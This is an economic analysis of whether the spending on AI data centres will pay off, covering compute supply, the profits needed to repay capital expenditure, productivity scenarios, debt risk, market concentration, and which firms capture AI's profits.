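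Physical supplies could run short sooner. In December 2026, Android Authority reported an estimate by the market researcher IDC that AI orders and supply agreements already take about half of the world's available memory-chip capacity. New data centres also need electricity, and power stations and transmission lines take years to build. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for the text and code that AI models produce appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A company short of chips has to choose between serving paying customers and running experiments, and investors who want profits soon may prefer that it serve customers.

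This case is persuasive about chips over five years or more, but much less so about the next year or two. A sceptic in 2024 could have correctly called reasoning models a one-off gain, but another gain followed. The improvement in AI's own research ability is also new, so past slowdowns are weak evidence about it.

A slowdown would probably show up first in the inputs, because companies need months to install chips and train models on them. The loss of new models would come next, and the capability index after that:

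| Measure | Pace in late 2026 | Sign of a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power sold each quarter | 2.5-fold a year | Clearly slower growth for a full year |
| AI's efficiency at choosing experiments | Doubles every three months | Doubling takes a year or more |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Falls by 0.156 a year | New models in late 2027 still score about 0.73 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Rises by 14 points a year | Rises by 7 points or fewer, at every leading company |

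If the 2026 rate continued, OpenAI's best released model would have a loss of about 0.61 by late 2027, so a score near 0.73 would be clearly off the trend. A slowdown would take longer to detect in the capability index, because its scores are uncertain by about 3 points either way. If growth halved from 14 to 7 points a year, the best model would be only 3.5 points below the old trend after six months.

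Companies could also slow down on purpose. Pachocki proposed that they agree not to push pretraining loss past set limits until they can monitor their models well enough. Such an agreement would look much like a technical barrier in the data, so an investor who saw loss level off would need to check whether companies had stopped being able to lower it or had agreed not to. Ivanov estimates that a limit on loss would at most halve the pace of progress, because companies could keep improving their models in other ways.

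## Whether AI raises output enough to repay the spending on it

Even if AI models keep improving, the owners of data centres will get their money back only if customers use the models to produce more, or produce the same things more cheaply, and pay enough to use them. How much customers must pay depends on how much companies have spent and how long the equipment lasts.

### The profit that data centres need to earn

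Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, the five largest US technology spenders:

| Year | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion |
| 2023 | $150 billion |
| 2024 | $226 billion |
| 2025 | $381 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion |

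The 2026 forecast equals about 2.4 per cent of US GDP, while telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 per cent in the late 1990s. The forecast already looks too low. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four companies other than Oracle spent over $210 billion in the third quarter and expect to spend $720 to $740 billion in the full year. Oracle's $65 billion would bring the total to about $795 billion.

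Some of this money pays for warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing. If the companies would have kept spending $155 billion a year without the AI boom, the extra spending from 2024 to 2026 comes to about $940 billion, so $1 trillion is a convenient round figure for what AI has to repay.

Equipment that costs C, lasts n years and must return r a year has to earn

yearly profit = C × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

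Profit here means revenue minus running costs such as electricity and staff, before any deduction for the equipment wearing out. With $1 trillion of equipment, a five-year life and a 10 per cent return, the answer is $264 billion a year. The table varies the lifetime and the return:

| Lifetime | 7% return | 10% return | 15% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $381 billion | $402 billion | $438 billion |
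| 4 years | $295 billion | $315 billion | $350 billion |
| 5 years | $244 billion | $264 billion | $298 billion |
| 6 years | $210 billion | $230 billion | $264 billion |
| 10 years | $142 billion | $163 billion | $199 billion |

The profit needed to repay the spending depends more on how long the assets last than on the required return. At a 10 per cent return, halving the lifetime from six years to three raises the profit needed by about 75 per cent. With a six-year lifetime, more than doubling the return from 7 to 15 per cent raises it by only 26 per cent.

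Alphabet told investors that about 65 per cent of its technical investment in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on data centres. It expects the servers and networking equipment to last six years and the data centres seven to 40. If the data centres last 20 years on average, $1 trillion split this way needs to earn about $190 billion a year. If the servers last only three years, the required earnings rise to about $303 billion a year. Nobody yet knows whether three or six years is closer, because new chips make old ones uncompetitive but owners can still move old chips to easier work.

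These figures cover $1 trillion spent once. An industry that spends $1 trillion every year on equipment that lasts five years has five years' worth of equipment in use, and needs about $1.3 trillion of profit a year.

### What managers must expect

Wachter and Wachter use this spending to work out what managers expect, much as analysts use share prices to work out what investors expect. They divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Each sector's output is

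Y = z^(1 − α) × K^α

where K is capital, z is productivity and α, set at one third, is capital's share of output. Companies add capital until another dollar of it produces only enough to cover the required return and the wear on the equipment. For the AI sector, Wachter and Wachter assume a 15 per cent return and 25 per cent wear, so the last dollar has to produce 40 cents a year. In the model, the amount of capital that companies want rises in proportion to z. The calculation then has four steps:

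1. Assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment. The five companies then owned 155 ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion of capital.
2. Suppose they now want x times as much. In 2024 they replace the usual $155 billion and add (x − 1) × $620 billion. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock.
3. Over the four years they spend 620 × (1.75x − 0.75) billion dollars.
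4. Actual and expected spending for 2024 to 2027 is $2,452 billion, which makes x about 2.7.

Managers must therefore expect productivity in the AI sector to reach 2.7 times its level before the boom, because otherwise their investments would lose money. The sector produced only about 3.1 per cent of US output before the boom, so increasing its output to 2.7 times that level would add a little over 5 per cent to GDP.

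Wachter and Wachter then allow for more booms of the same size. They assume a 50 per cent chance that one arrives in 2029 and another 50 per cent chance in 2030:

| Further booms | Chance | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output | AI investment per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5.4% | 8% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 19.7% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | 58.2% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

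Only the 5.4 per cent figure comes from the spending data. The larger gains depend on the 50 per cent chances, which Wachter and Wachter chose to represent the greatest possible uncertainty. For the years after 2030, they use the price of the S&P 500 to estimate a 4 per cent yearly chance of a boom, so using their long-run forecasts to justify that price would be circular.

Even the 2.7 is uncertain. In slides on the same research, Wachter and Wachter calculate that it would be between 3.4 and 5.0 if companies did most of their catching up near the end of the period, as the rising totals suggest. It would be lower if some of today's spending were preparation for booms that haven't happened yet. Managers may also be wrong, as they were in the late 1990s, when companies laid too much optical fibre.

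### Fear of rivals

Companies may also overbuild because each expects to beat the others. Suppose a market needs $100 billion of data centres and three companies each expect to win half of it. Together they build $150 billion worth, although each has invested sensibly given its own forecast.

To test this, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company separately. The productivity gain needed is 2.0-fold for Amazon, 2.5-fold for Meta, 3.1-fold for Alphabet, 3.6-fold for Microsoft and 6.1-fold for Oracle. They conclude that the implied gain is large even for individual companies.

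The test doesn't fully answer the objection, because a company that expects to take its rivals' customers also needs more capital. On the same assumptions, Amazon owned $256 billion of capital before the boom and now wants about $510 billion. That is less than the $620 billion the five companies owned together, so Amazon's spending would make sense without any productivity gain if it expected to take over the whole existing market. The same is true of each of the other four. Such beliefs would be extreme, but if the five companies' expected market shares add up to only 150 per cent, the implied productivity gain still falls from 2.7-fold to 1.8-fold, and the gain in GDP from about 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

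Spending by newer companies is some evidence that fear isn't the whole explanation. Elon Musk's xAI and four specialist data-centre owners, including CoreWeave, spent about $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025. Their spending grew faster than the five giants' spending, although they have no old search or software business to defend. But the specialists sell much of their computing power to the giants, so their spending may reflect the giants' fear.

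### How much output would have to rise

Forecasts of AI's effect on output differ enormously, mostly because economists put different numbers into similar calculations. In the simplest version,

gain in TFP ≈ share of work AI can do × share of that work where people use it × gain on each task × labour's share of income

Acemoglu's low 2024 estimate, mentioned in the first section, assumes that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks, that using it would be worthwhile in about 23 per cent of those, and that it would save about 27 per cent of their labour costs. With labour's share a little under 60 per cent, these assumptions imply that TFP rises by about 0.7 per cent over ten years.

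Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) built three scenarios for 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, without saying how likely each is. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, published the study.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work where people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
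| Share of AI use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth by 2030 | 2.4% a year | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario has almost the same inputs as Acemoglu's estimate but reaches them in under four years instead of ten. Each of the first three inputs is between 2.5 and about 3.5 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. Because these inputs are multiplied together, the TFP gain is almost 20 times as large. GDP rises by more than TFP because companies also add capital.

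All three scenarios leave out advances in robotics and most of the feedback from AI that does AI research, so their estimates could be too low if the loop described in the previous section develops. Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults about AI's abilities and use. The median GDP gain implied by their answers was 8.6 per cent, close to the gain in the substantial scenario.

The scenarios give a rough idea of how much output must rise to repay the spending. Without AI, US GDP in 2030 would be about $33 trillion in 2024 prices, and 40 per cent of it, or $13 trillion, would go to owners of capital before depreciation. AI adds about $0.4 trillion a year to this income in the modest scenario, $2.5 trillion in the substantial one and $10.7 trillion in the extreme one.

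Suppose the five companies spend $1 trillion a year until 2030, including $845 billion on AI, and that the equipment lasts five years. To earn a 10 per cent return, they would need about $1.1 trillion of extra profit a year. The modest scenario provides far less than that, and the substantial one more than twice as much. Interpolating between the two suggests that AI would have to raise US GDP by about 4 per cent by 2030 to produce that profit.

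The true figure could be lower, because American companies also sell AI abroad, or higher, because the calculation assigns all the extra income to data-centre owners and some of it will go to other companies. Still, an investor can expect the spending to pay off without expecting explosive growth, but one who believes the modest scenario should expect large losses.

### What has happened to output

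Recent US productivity figures look good, but they are weak evidence about AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, and by 2.4 per cent over the full year. The first estimates were 3.6 per cent for the quarter and, in the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2.1 per cent for the year, so a quarterly figure can change a lot within weeks.

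Output per hour has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019. The faster growth began three years before ChatGPT was released, and it is only about equal to the average since 1947 of 2.2 per cent.

AI use is probably still too limited to explain much of the improvement. Korinek and colleagues report that 18 per cent of US firms used AI in late 2025. These firms tended to be large and employed about 32 per cent of workers. Most use AI for only some of their work, so the study assumes that in mid-2026 AI could do 14 per cent of all work and that people used it for a tenth of that. Field trials and data from leading firms suggest gains of roughly 35 to 57 per cent on the tasks where people use it. Together, these figures imply that AI has so far raised TFP by only about 0.25 to 0.4 per cent in total.

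GDP growth is even harder to interpret, because building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone uses it. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent. Wiseman's *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026), which drew on the first estimate, reported that investment in information-processing equipment rose at a rate of 37.4 per cent.

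Much of that equipment comes from abroad. If an American company buys a $3 million rack of servers assembled in Mexico, investment rises by $3 million, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract, so GDP doesn't change. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) therefore describes AI investment's net contribution as more modest than the headline figure. After the revisions, Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that investment in computers and software added about as much to GDP as imports of computers and chips subtracted. This comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations.

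Technology investment, net of imports, accounted for about a fifth of US growth in the first nine months of 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026). In the first quarter, subtracting imports cut its contribution from over 1 to about 0.3 percentage points. People who claimed that AI investment alone was keeping the US economy growing usually didn't subtract imports.

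### What customers are paying

Revenue is a more direct test than GDP. OpenAI and Anthropic take in about $50 billion and $68 billion a year, or $118 billion together. The extra $940 billion that the five companies spent from 2024 to 2026 needs to earn about $248 billion a year in profit. The two developers' combined revenue is less than half of that, even before subtracting staff costs.

That comparison leaves out a lot of AI income. Google and Meta use AI to sell more advertising, and other businesses rent data centres to run their own models. But adding the cloud companies' revenue to the developers' would count some dollars twice, because OpenAI and Anthropic pay much of what they earn to cloud companies. Carpinelli and colleagues put the combined revenue of the three largest cloud businesses at about $350 billion over the year to autumn 2025, though most of it probably came from ordinary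 computing.

The same study gives a much more optimistic calculation for a single rack of 72 AI chips. Buying and housing the rack costs about $4.5 million, running it costs about $0.2 million a year, and cloud companies charge between $6.6 and $10.1 million a year to rent it. At those prices a fully used rack pays for itself in less than nine months.

This is good evidence that computing power was scarce, but it doesn't prove that the spending will pay off. Large customers negotiate discounts, and prices may fall as companies finish more data centres. Some of the biggest renters are AI developers that pay partly with investors' money. If those investors stopped funding them, the rent could disappear even though the rack had seemed profitable.

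Vicky Redwood of the consultancy Capital Economics calculates that AI revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify planned spending, Ma reported. That is about 78 per cent a year over four years. Anthropic has recently grown much faster than this, and OpenAI much more slowly. Amazon told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028, but that figure includes computing unrelated to AI.

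### Why a delay looks like failure

New technology often costs money before it raises output. Carpinelli and colleagues expect the deeper gains from AI to come slowly, as companies redesign their work and develop new products. Suppose two companies each move 5 per cent of their staff from normal work to an AI project, and output falls by 5 per cent in both. Their productivity figures look the same for three years, until one project raises output by 20 per cent and the other fails.

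The "weak links" described in the first section also limit how much AI raises total output. Korinek and colleagues assume that when AI cuts the cost of a task to a quarter, that task's share of total spending falls by roughly half. A task that made up 10 per cent of costs would then make up about 5 per cent, and the next improvement of the same size would matter only half as much, so gains keep growing only if AI spreads to new kinds of work.

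The table shows how similar the three scenarios look at first. The figures for 2026 and 2027 are approximate because they come from applying the study's adoption curves to the simple TFP formula.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI where it can do the work, mid-2026 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Use at the end of 2027 | 14% | 19% | 25% |
| Use at the start of 2030 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
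| TFP gain by mid-2026 | 0.25% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| TFP gain by the end of 2027 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| TFP gain by the start of 2030 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |

At the end of 2027, the modest and substantial scenarios differ by only about half a percentage point of TFP. The latest revision to a single quarter changed the level of output per hour by about 0.3 per cent, so the difference could easily be hard to see in official statistics. Surveys of AI use will probably distinguish the scenarios sooner, though a firm can use AI heavily without gaining much from it. Investors should also watch whether customers renew their contracts at full price after the trial period.

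The delay makes optimistic forecasts hard to disprove for a few years, but data centres have to bring in revenue sooner than that. If a server lasts five years and customers pay little for the first two, nearly all the profit has to come from the last three. To return 10 per cent, $1 trillion of servers would then need to earn about $487 billion a year for three years, instead of $264 billion a year for five.

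### Signs of accelerating growth

In his 2021 paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus tested a more extreme possibility, that computers could replace labour so easily that growth would keep speeding up. If so, companies would put a growing share of their money into information technology, owners of capital would receive a growing share of income, and productivity and wages would rise faster and faster. Most of these signs were missing from his data, and he concluded that such an acceleration wasn't near.

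Recent figures allow a partial update:

| Sign | Latest evidence | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | 2.3% a year since 2019, against 2.2% since 1947 | Not beyond the long-run average |
| Capital receives more of income | Labour's share is 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947 | Yes |
| Information technology makes up more of all capital | AI capital rises from about 0.9% in 2022 to about 2% at the end of 2026 | Yes |
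| Wage growth speeds up | Real hourly pay rose by 0.7% in the past year | No |

The estimate for AI capital applies Wachter and Wachter's assumptions about wear to the five companies' spending. The income figures are good for shareholders, but labour's share was falling for decades before modern AI, so its latest fall is weak evidence that growth is accelerating. AI capital is still a very small part of total capital. These signs are compatible with a useful new technology, but they don't yet show that growth is speeding up without limit.

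### Debt and the prospect of an investment slump

Companies are running out of their own cash to pay for construction. Fitzgerald calculates that the combined free cash flow (the money left after investment) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell by 70 per cent in a year, to $62 billion. In the third quarter it was negative at all of them except Microsoft. Alphabet had promised $924 billion of future purchases, which it will have to pay for even if demand is lower than expected.

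Capital expenditure does not include all of the obligations. Meta's, for example, excludes most of the roughly $41 billion cost of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, because Meta owns only 20 per cent of them and has agreed to lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029.

Debt makes mistakes more expensive. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million, lasts five years and earns $26.4 million a year, enough for a 10 per cent return. If the owner borrows $70 million at 7 per cent, the lender receives about $17.1 million a year. The remaining $9.3 million a year gives the owner a return of nearly 17 per cent on the other $30 million.

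If earnings are a quarter lower than expected, an owner without debt gets back roughly the original investment, while the owner with debt loses more than half of the $30 million. If earnings are 40 per cent lower, they no longer cover the payments to the lender, and banks and bondholders start to share the loss.

Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the short life of AI equipment adds to the danger, because companies must keep paying for replacements even after demand stops growing. If companies assume in their accounts that chips last longer than they do, they will overstate their profits until they correct the mistake. Redwood thinks higher energy prices or higher long-term interest rates could make the building boom harder to finance.

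Redwood expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and then fall by about 10 per cent in 2028, but she does not expect a severe US downturn. Such a fall would take only about 0.1 per cent off US GDP because much of the equipment is imported, while Taiwan and South Korea would suffer more. The companies investing in AI plan to spend more in 2027. Redwood is much more optimistic about the technology than about the spending, and expects AI to raise US productivity by about 1 per cent a year for several years.

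A fall in investment wouldn't by itself prove that AI had failed. In Wachter and Wachter's scenario without further booms, managers are right about the 2.7-fold gain, yet yearly AI investment drops to $441 billion after 2030, well under half of the 2027 estimate. It drops because companies have finished expanding and only need to replace old equipment. Data-centre owners could still do well, but the companies that sell them chips would lose more than half of their orders.

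## Which firms keep the profits from AI

AI could raise output enough to repay the spending on it and still leave some of its makers with very little profit. That happened with solar power. Panels became far cheaper and buyers installed many more of them, but the main subsidiary of Suntech, the world's largest panel maker in 2011, went bankrupt in 2013. Suntech's rivals could make nearly the same panel, so most of the gain went to customers.

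### How much innovators usually keep

William Nordhaus estimated in a 2004 working paper that US innovators kept only about 2.2 per cent of the value their innovations created for society between 1948 and 2001. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he extended the estimates to major industries and again found that innovators kept only a tiny fraction. If an alchemist discovered how to turn lead into gold, the price of gold would collapse once others learned the recipe, so the alchemist would earn less than today's gold price implies.

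A company that cuts its costs can keep its price and earn more, or pass the saving on to customers. If innovators kept much of the gain, profits should rise noticeably when productivity grows quickly. Nordhaus compared profits with productivity growth across the US economy outside farming and found only a weak link. He estimated that innovators keep about 7 per cent of a saving at first, and that this share shrinks by about 20 per cent a year as rivals catch up.

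Suppose an innovation saves society $100 a year for ever. The innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second, and so on. The formula for a growing payout also works for a shrinking one, with growth of minus 20 per cent. At a 9 per cent discount rate,

innovator's share = [7 ÷ (0.09 + 0.20)] ÷ [100 ÷ 0.09] = $24 ÷ $1,111 = 2.2%

If the advantage faded by only 5 per cent a year, the innovator would keep 4.5 per cent.

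The estimate is an average, so a few companies may keep far more while many lose money. It also leaves out gains that innovators take as pay, and the data end before Google and Facebook became large.

Nordhaus counts only profit above an ordinary return on capital. Data-centre owners could therefore earn their 10 per cent a year even if competition removed all of this extra profit. But a company can't be worth much more than its assets cost unless investors expect it to earn extra profit.

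In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, AI adds about $2.7 trillion a year to US output by 2030. If innovators kept 2.2 per cent of that, as Nordhaus's estimate implies, they would earn about $60 billion a year. If those profits grew by 4 per cent a year and investors required a 7 per cent return, they would be worth about $2 trillion, slightly more than Anthropic alone was worth after its first day of trading. The same calculation gives about $8 trillion in the extreme scenario, and sales abroad would add to both figures. For AI to add $10 trillion to share values in the substantial scenario, beyond the cost of the equipment, innovators would have to keep about 11 per cent of the gain, five times Nordhaus's estimate.

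### How concentrated the index is

The ten largest companies made up almost 40 per cent of the S&P 500 in September 2026, up from 17 per cent in 2015, according to Carlson (2026), in *It's a Concentrated World*. For July, Chase gives roughly 38 per cent, while Greenberg (2026), in *Is the S&P 500 still diversified?*, gives 43 per cent. Some counts are lower because they list Alphabet's two share classes separately, so their top ten includes only nine companies.

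Economists summarise concentration with the effective number of firms, which is the number of equal-sized companies that would make an index equally concentrated:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of squared weights)

The table uses the weights that Snowball Analytics' *SPDR S&P 500 ETF Trust* gives for a large index fund, with Alphabet's shares combined.

| Company | Weight | Weight squared |
|---|---|---|
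| Nvidia | 7.9% | 0.00624 |
| Apple | 6.7% | 0.00449 |
| Microsoft | 5.6% | 0.00314 |
| Alphabet | 5.4% | 0.00292 |
| Amazon | 4.0% | 0.00160 |
| Broadcom | 3.0% | 0.00090 |
| Meta | 2.0% | 0.00040 |
| Micron | 1.5% | 0.00023 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 1.5% | 0.00023 |
| The other 491, if all equal | 62.4% | 0.00079 |
| Total | 100% | 0.0209 |

The effective number is 1 ÷ 0.0209, or about 48. The other 491 companies aren't equal in size, so the true figure is lower, but it can't be below about 34 because none of them is larger than JPMorgan.

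Even an effective number of 34 may make the index look safer than it is. Every company named in the table except Apple and JPMorgan either builds AI data centres or sells chips for them. If those seven companies' shares rose and fell as one, the effective number would be only about 11.

Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan calculated in September 2025 that AI-related companies had accounted for 75 per cent of the S&P 500's return and 80 per cent of its earnings growth since the release of ChatGPT.

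If the ten largest companies lost half their value and all other shares stayed the same, the index would fall by 20 per cent. The other companies would have to rise by a third to make up the loss. If they also fell, by 10 per cent, the index would lose 26 per cent. After the 20 per cent fall, the ten companies would still make up a quarter of the index, more than the 18 to 23 per cent that RBC Wealth Management's *The ‘Great Narrowing’* gives for 1990 to 2015.

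### Why concentration doesn't prove that investors are wrong

A few companies have historically produced most of the stock market's gains. In *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (2018), Hendrik Bessembinder studied about 26,000 US shares from 1926 to 2016 and found that most earned less over their lifetimes than short-term government debt. The best 4 per cent of companies accounted for all of the market's net gain over government debt, and just 90 companies accounted for more than half of it.

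Compounding can produce this pattern even if investors make no mistakes. Suppose many companies start at $1, and in each decade every company is equally likely to triple in value or lose two thirds of it. After four decades, one company in 16 has tripled every time and is worth $81. Those companies make up about 66 per cent of the total value, although every company started with the same chances.

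Bessembinder's result doesn't show that today's largest companies are worth their prices, because he could identify the winners only in hindsight. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *In the Shadows of Giants* reports that the ten largest companies last made up this much of the S&P 500 in the mid-1960s. General Motors was one of the largest companies then and went bankrupt in 2009, but the index is now almost 90 times its mid-1965 level, not adjusted for inflation.

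Carlson's stronger reassurance is that the ten largest companies also earn almost 40 per cent of the index's profits, so investors pay about as much for each dollar of their profit as they do for other companies'. He adds that most foreign markets are more concentrated, with two companies making up almost half of South Korea's. But those two, Samsung and SK Hynix, make memory chips and depend on the same data-centre spending. The danger for shareholders is that these companies' profits won't last.

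### Who gets paid when someone uses AI

When a customer pays for AI, the money usually passes through several companies. PitchBook estimated Anthropic's gross margin at 44 per cent, which would mean that 56 cents of each dollar of revenue went on direct costs, mostly computing. Cloud companies received much of that money and spent part of it on chips.

In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after direct costs. Developers have written software for its chips since 2007, so switching to a rival takes time and money. Rival chip designers also need the same scarce capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips. But this margin gives large customers a strong reason to design their own chips, and Google and Amazon already do. TSMC and the memory-chip makers can also take part of the margin by raising their prices.

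Cloud companies profit because chips, electricity and finished buildings are in short supply, and because customers find it hard to move their data elsewhere. At the rental prices in Carpinelli and colleagues' example, a rack of 72 AI chips brings in at least $6.6 million a year. The owner needs only about $1.4 million a year to cover running costs and earn 10 per cent on the $4.5 million rack over five years. Competition could cut rents by almost 80 per cent before the owner's return fell below 10 per cent. If companies build too much, rents could fall further, because an owner is better off renting out an existing rack for anything above its running cost than leaving it idle.

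Some of today's demand also comes from within the industry. Lu cites a warning from the Bank for International Settlements that more than half of investment in AI firms comes from other AI firms. The firms that receive it then buy their backers' products, so some of the backers' profits depend on continued investment.

Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI can charge more while their models are clearly better, but rivals are close behind. Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Companies that run an open-weight model themselves pay for computing but not for the developer's profit. Closed models also compete on price. The tester Artificial Analysis found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon matched Claude Fable 5.2 as a coding agent at about half the cost per task.

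Customers can use much cheaper models for easier work. Meta's Muse Ember scored 36 on Artificial Analysis' general index, compared with 44 for Meta's Muse Wonder, but Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task. Fable 5.2 scored 65, so Ember can't replace it on the hardest tasks. A developer's profit therefore depends partly on how much customers will pay for work that cheaper models can't yet do.

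Customers can switch between models easily. Borri and colleagues found that the average account on OpenRouter uses more than five models, and that 70 per cent of users buy from at least two providers. These users probably switch more than most customers, since OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy. A bank that has tested one developer's model for a year and connected it to its own systems will find it harder to switch.

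Developers' revenue has grown rapidly despite this competition, which suggests that a lead of a few months can be worth a lot. But the income from each lead has to fund the next model. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month, after running costs, while it is the best available. A three-month lead would only recover the development cost, so the developer would make a profit only if customers kept using the model after a better one appeared.

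### When better AI hurt Nvidia

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for the model underlying R1 cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company.

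A better and cheaper model was good for AI users but possibly bad for companies that sell computing power. Apple's shares rose by about 3 per cent that day, and Meta's by about 2 per cent. Investors seem to have changed their minds about who would profit from AI while still believing it was useful.

Whether cheaper AI reduces chip sales depends on how much more AI people use. Suppose each task needs 90 per cent less computing and the price falls in proportion. Customers would then have to run ten times as many tasks to keep demand for computing level. If they run six times as many, demand falls by 40 per cent, and if they run 16 times as many, it rises by 60 per cent. The economist William Stanley Jevons described such an increase in 1865, after more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

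Demand for chips kept growing after DeepSeek's release. The five largest technology spenders raised their capital expenditure by more than two thirds in 2025. Nvidia's shares were above their pre-release price by June 2025, and in October it became the first company worth $5 trillion.

The recovery doesn't prove that cheaper AI always sells more chips, because reasoning models, which use more computing for each answer, were also spreading that year. Investors who sold Nvidia shares in January were wrong about what came next, but the risk they feared remains. A larger gain in efficiency could reduce chip sales if it came when customers already had most of the AI they wanted.

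### What investors thought ChatGPT would do to other companies

Companies that use AI in their work may profit from it without selling any. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, measured how investors valued this possibility after the release of ChatGPT. The study had four steps:

1. Give a language model descriptions of 19,265 work tasks, and ask whether tools like ChatGPT could at least halve the time each one takes without reducing quality.
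2. Average the answers over the tasks in each occupation.
3. Use millions of online job profiles to find each listed US company's mix of occupations, and calculate its exposure.
4. Sort the companies into five groups by exposure, and compare their share returns.

In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, the most exposed fifth of companies returned 0.44 percentage points more per day than the least exposed fifth, or almost 5 per cent over the 11 trading days. By the end of March 2023 the gap was over 9 per cent.

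ChatGPT's release is only one event, so other news in those two weeks could have helped the same companies. But the two groups' returns had shown no clear gap before the release, and the gap that opened in those two weeks didn't close afterwards. It also appeared within industries and when the researchers left out the technology sector, so it wasn't only a rally in companies that sell AI. Some industries lost value overall, including finance and transport, though within finance the more exposed companies did better than the less exposed.

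The gains seem to come mostly from employing fewer people. In a later version of the study, Eisfeldt and colleagues found that job advertisements fell by 8 per cent more, and wages by 0.6 per cent more, in occupations whose exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher. The effect on share prices was also stronger when AI could do the core tasks of a job, not just the supplementary ones. Olivier Dessaint's *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"* (2025) notes that financial analysts raised their earnings forecasts for exposed companies but not their sales forecasts, which is what cost-cutting would produce.

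Rivals can often copy cost savings. Suppose a company sells a service for $100 and spends $90 to provide it. If AI cuts this cost to $80 for that company alone, its profit doubles from $10 to $20. If every competitor makes the same saving and they all still set prices a ninth above cost, the price falls to about $89 and the profit to about $9. Customers receive the whole saving, and the company needs to sell more to earn what it did before.

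Eisfeldt and her co-authors argue that companies' own data can protect some of their gains from AI. Exposed companies with more data gained more value, and a new competitor can't easily copy years of customer records. Schubert reports in the Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight 2* (2026) that exposed companies were more likely to start using AI if they already had many workers with technical skills. The leaders in an industry could therefore pull further ahead, which would benefit their shareholders but not investors who own shares across the whole industry.

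### Why software shares fell in 2026

IBM ranked highest on the study's measure of exposure, followed by companies in fields such as data processing, publishing and telecommunications. In February 2026, after Anthropic released a tool for legal work, two similar companies that sell legal information, Thomson Reuters and RELX, each lost more than a tenth of their market value in a day.

In 2022, investors rewarded companies that could use AI to do their own work more cheaply. By 2026, they worried that customers would use AI instead of buying from those companies. A business that pays $50 a month for each employee who uses a program might write its own version with AI, or need fewer employees. If the number of employees using the program falls from 100 to 80, the software company loses 20 per cent of its revenue from that business, even if the business likes the program.

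The fall of a third in software shares doesn't mean investors expect the companies to fail. At a 7 per cent discount rate, a share whose payouts are expected to grow by 4 per cent a year for ever loses a third of its value if expected growth drops to 2.5 per cent. If three quarters of a share's value comes from payouts after year ten, a 44 per cent chance that those payouts disappear would also produce a fall of a third.

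Software companies that hold important records, such as payroll or medical files, probably have the best protection, because mistakes in them are serious and customers may be unwilling to move. But a customer can leave the records where they are and use another company's AI to work with them. The software company would then keep the customer but lose the chance to charge for the AI service.

### Profits that listed shares miss

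People who buy only listed shares can't invest directly in some of the companies that may profit most from AI. Lu reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Waymo received two thirds of the $300 billion that venture investors put in worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. The public couldn't buy shares in Anthropic until November, and OpenAI remains private.

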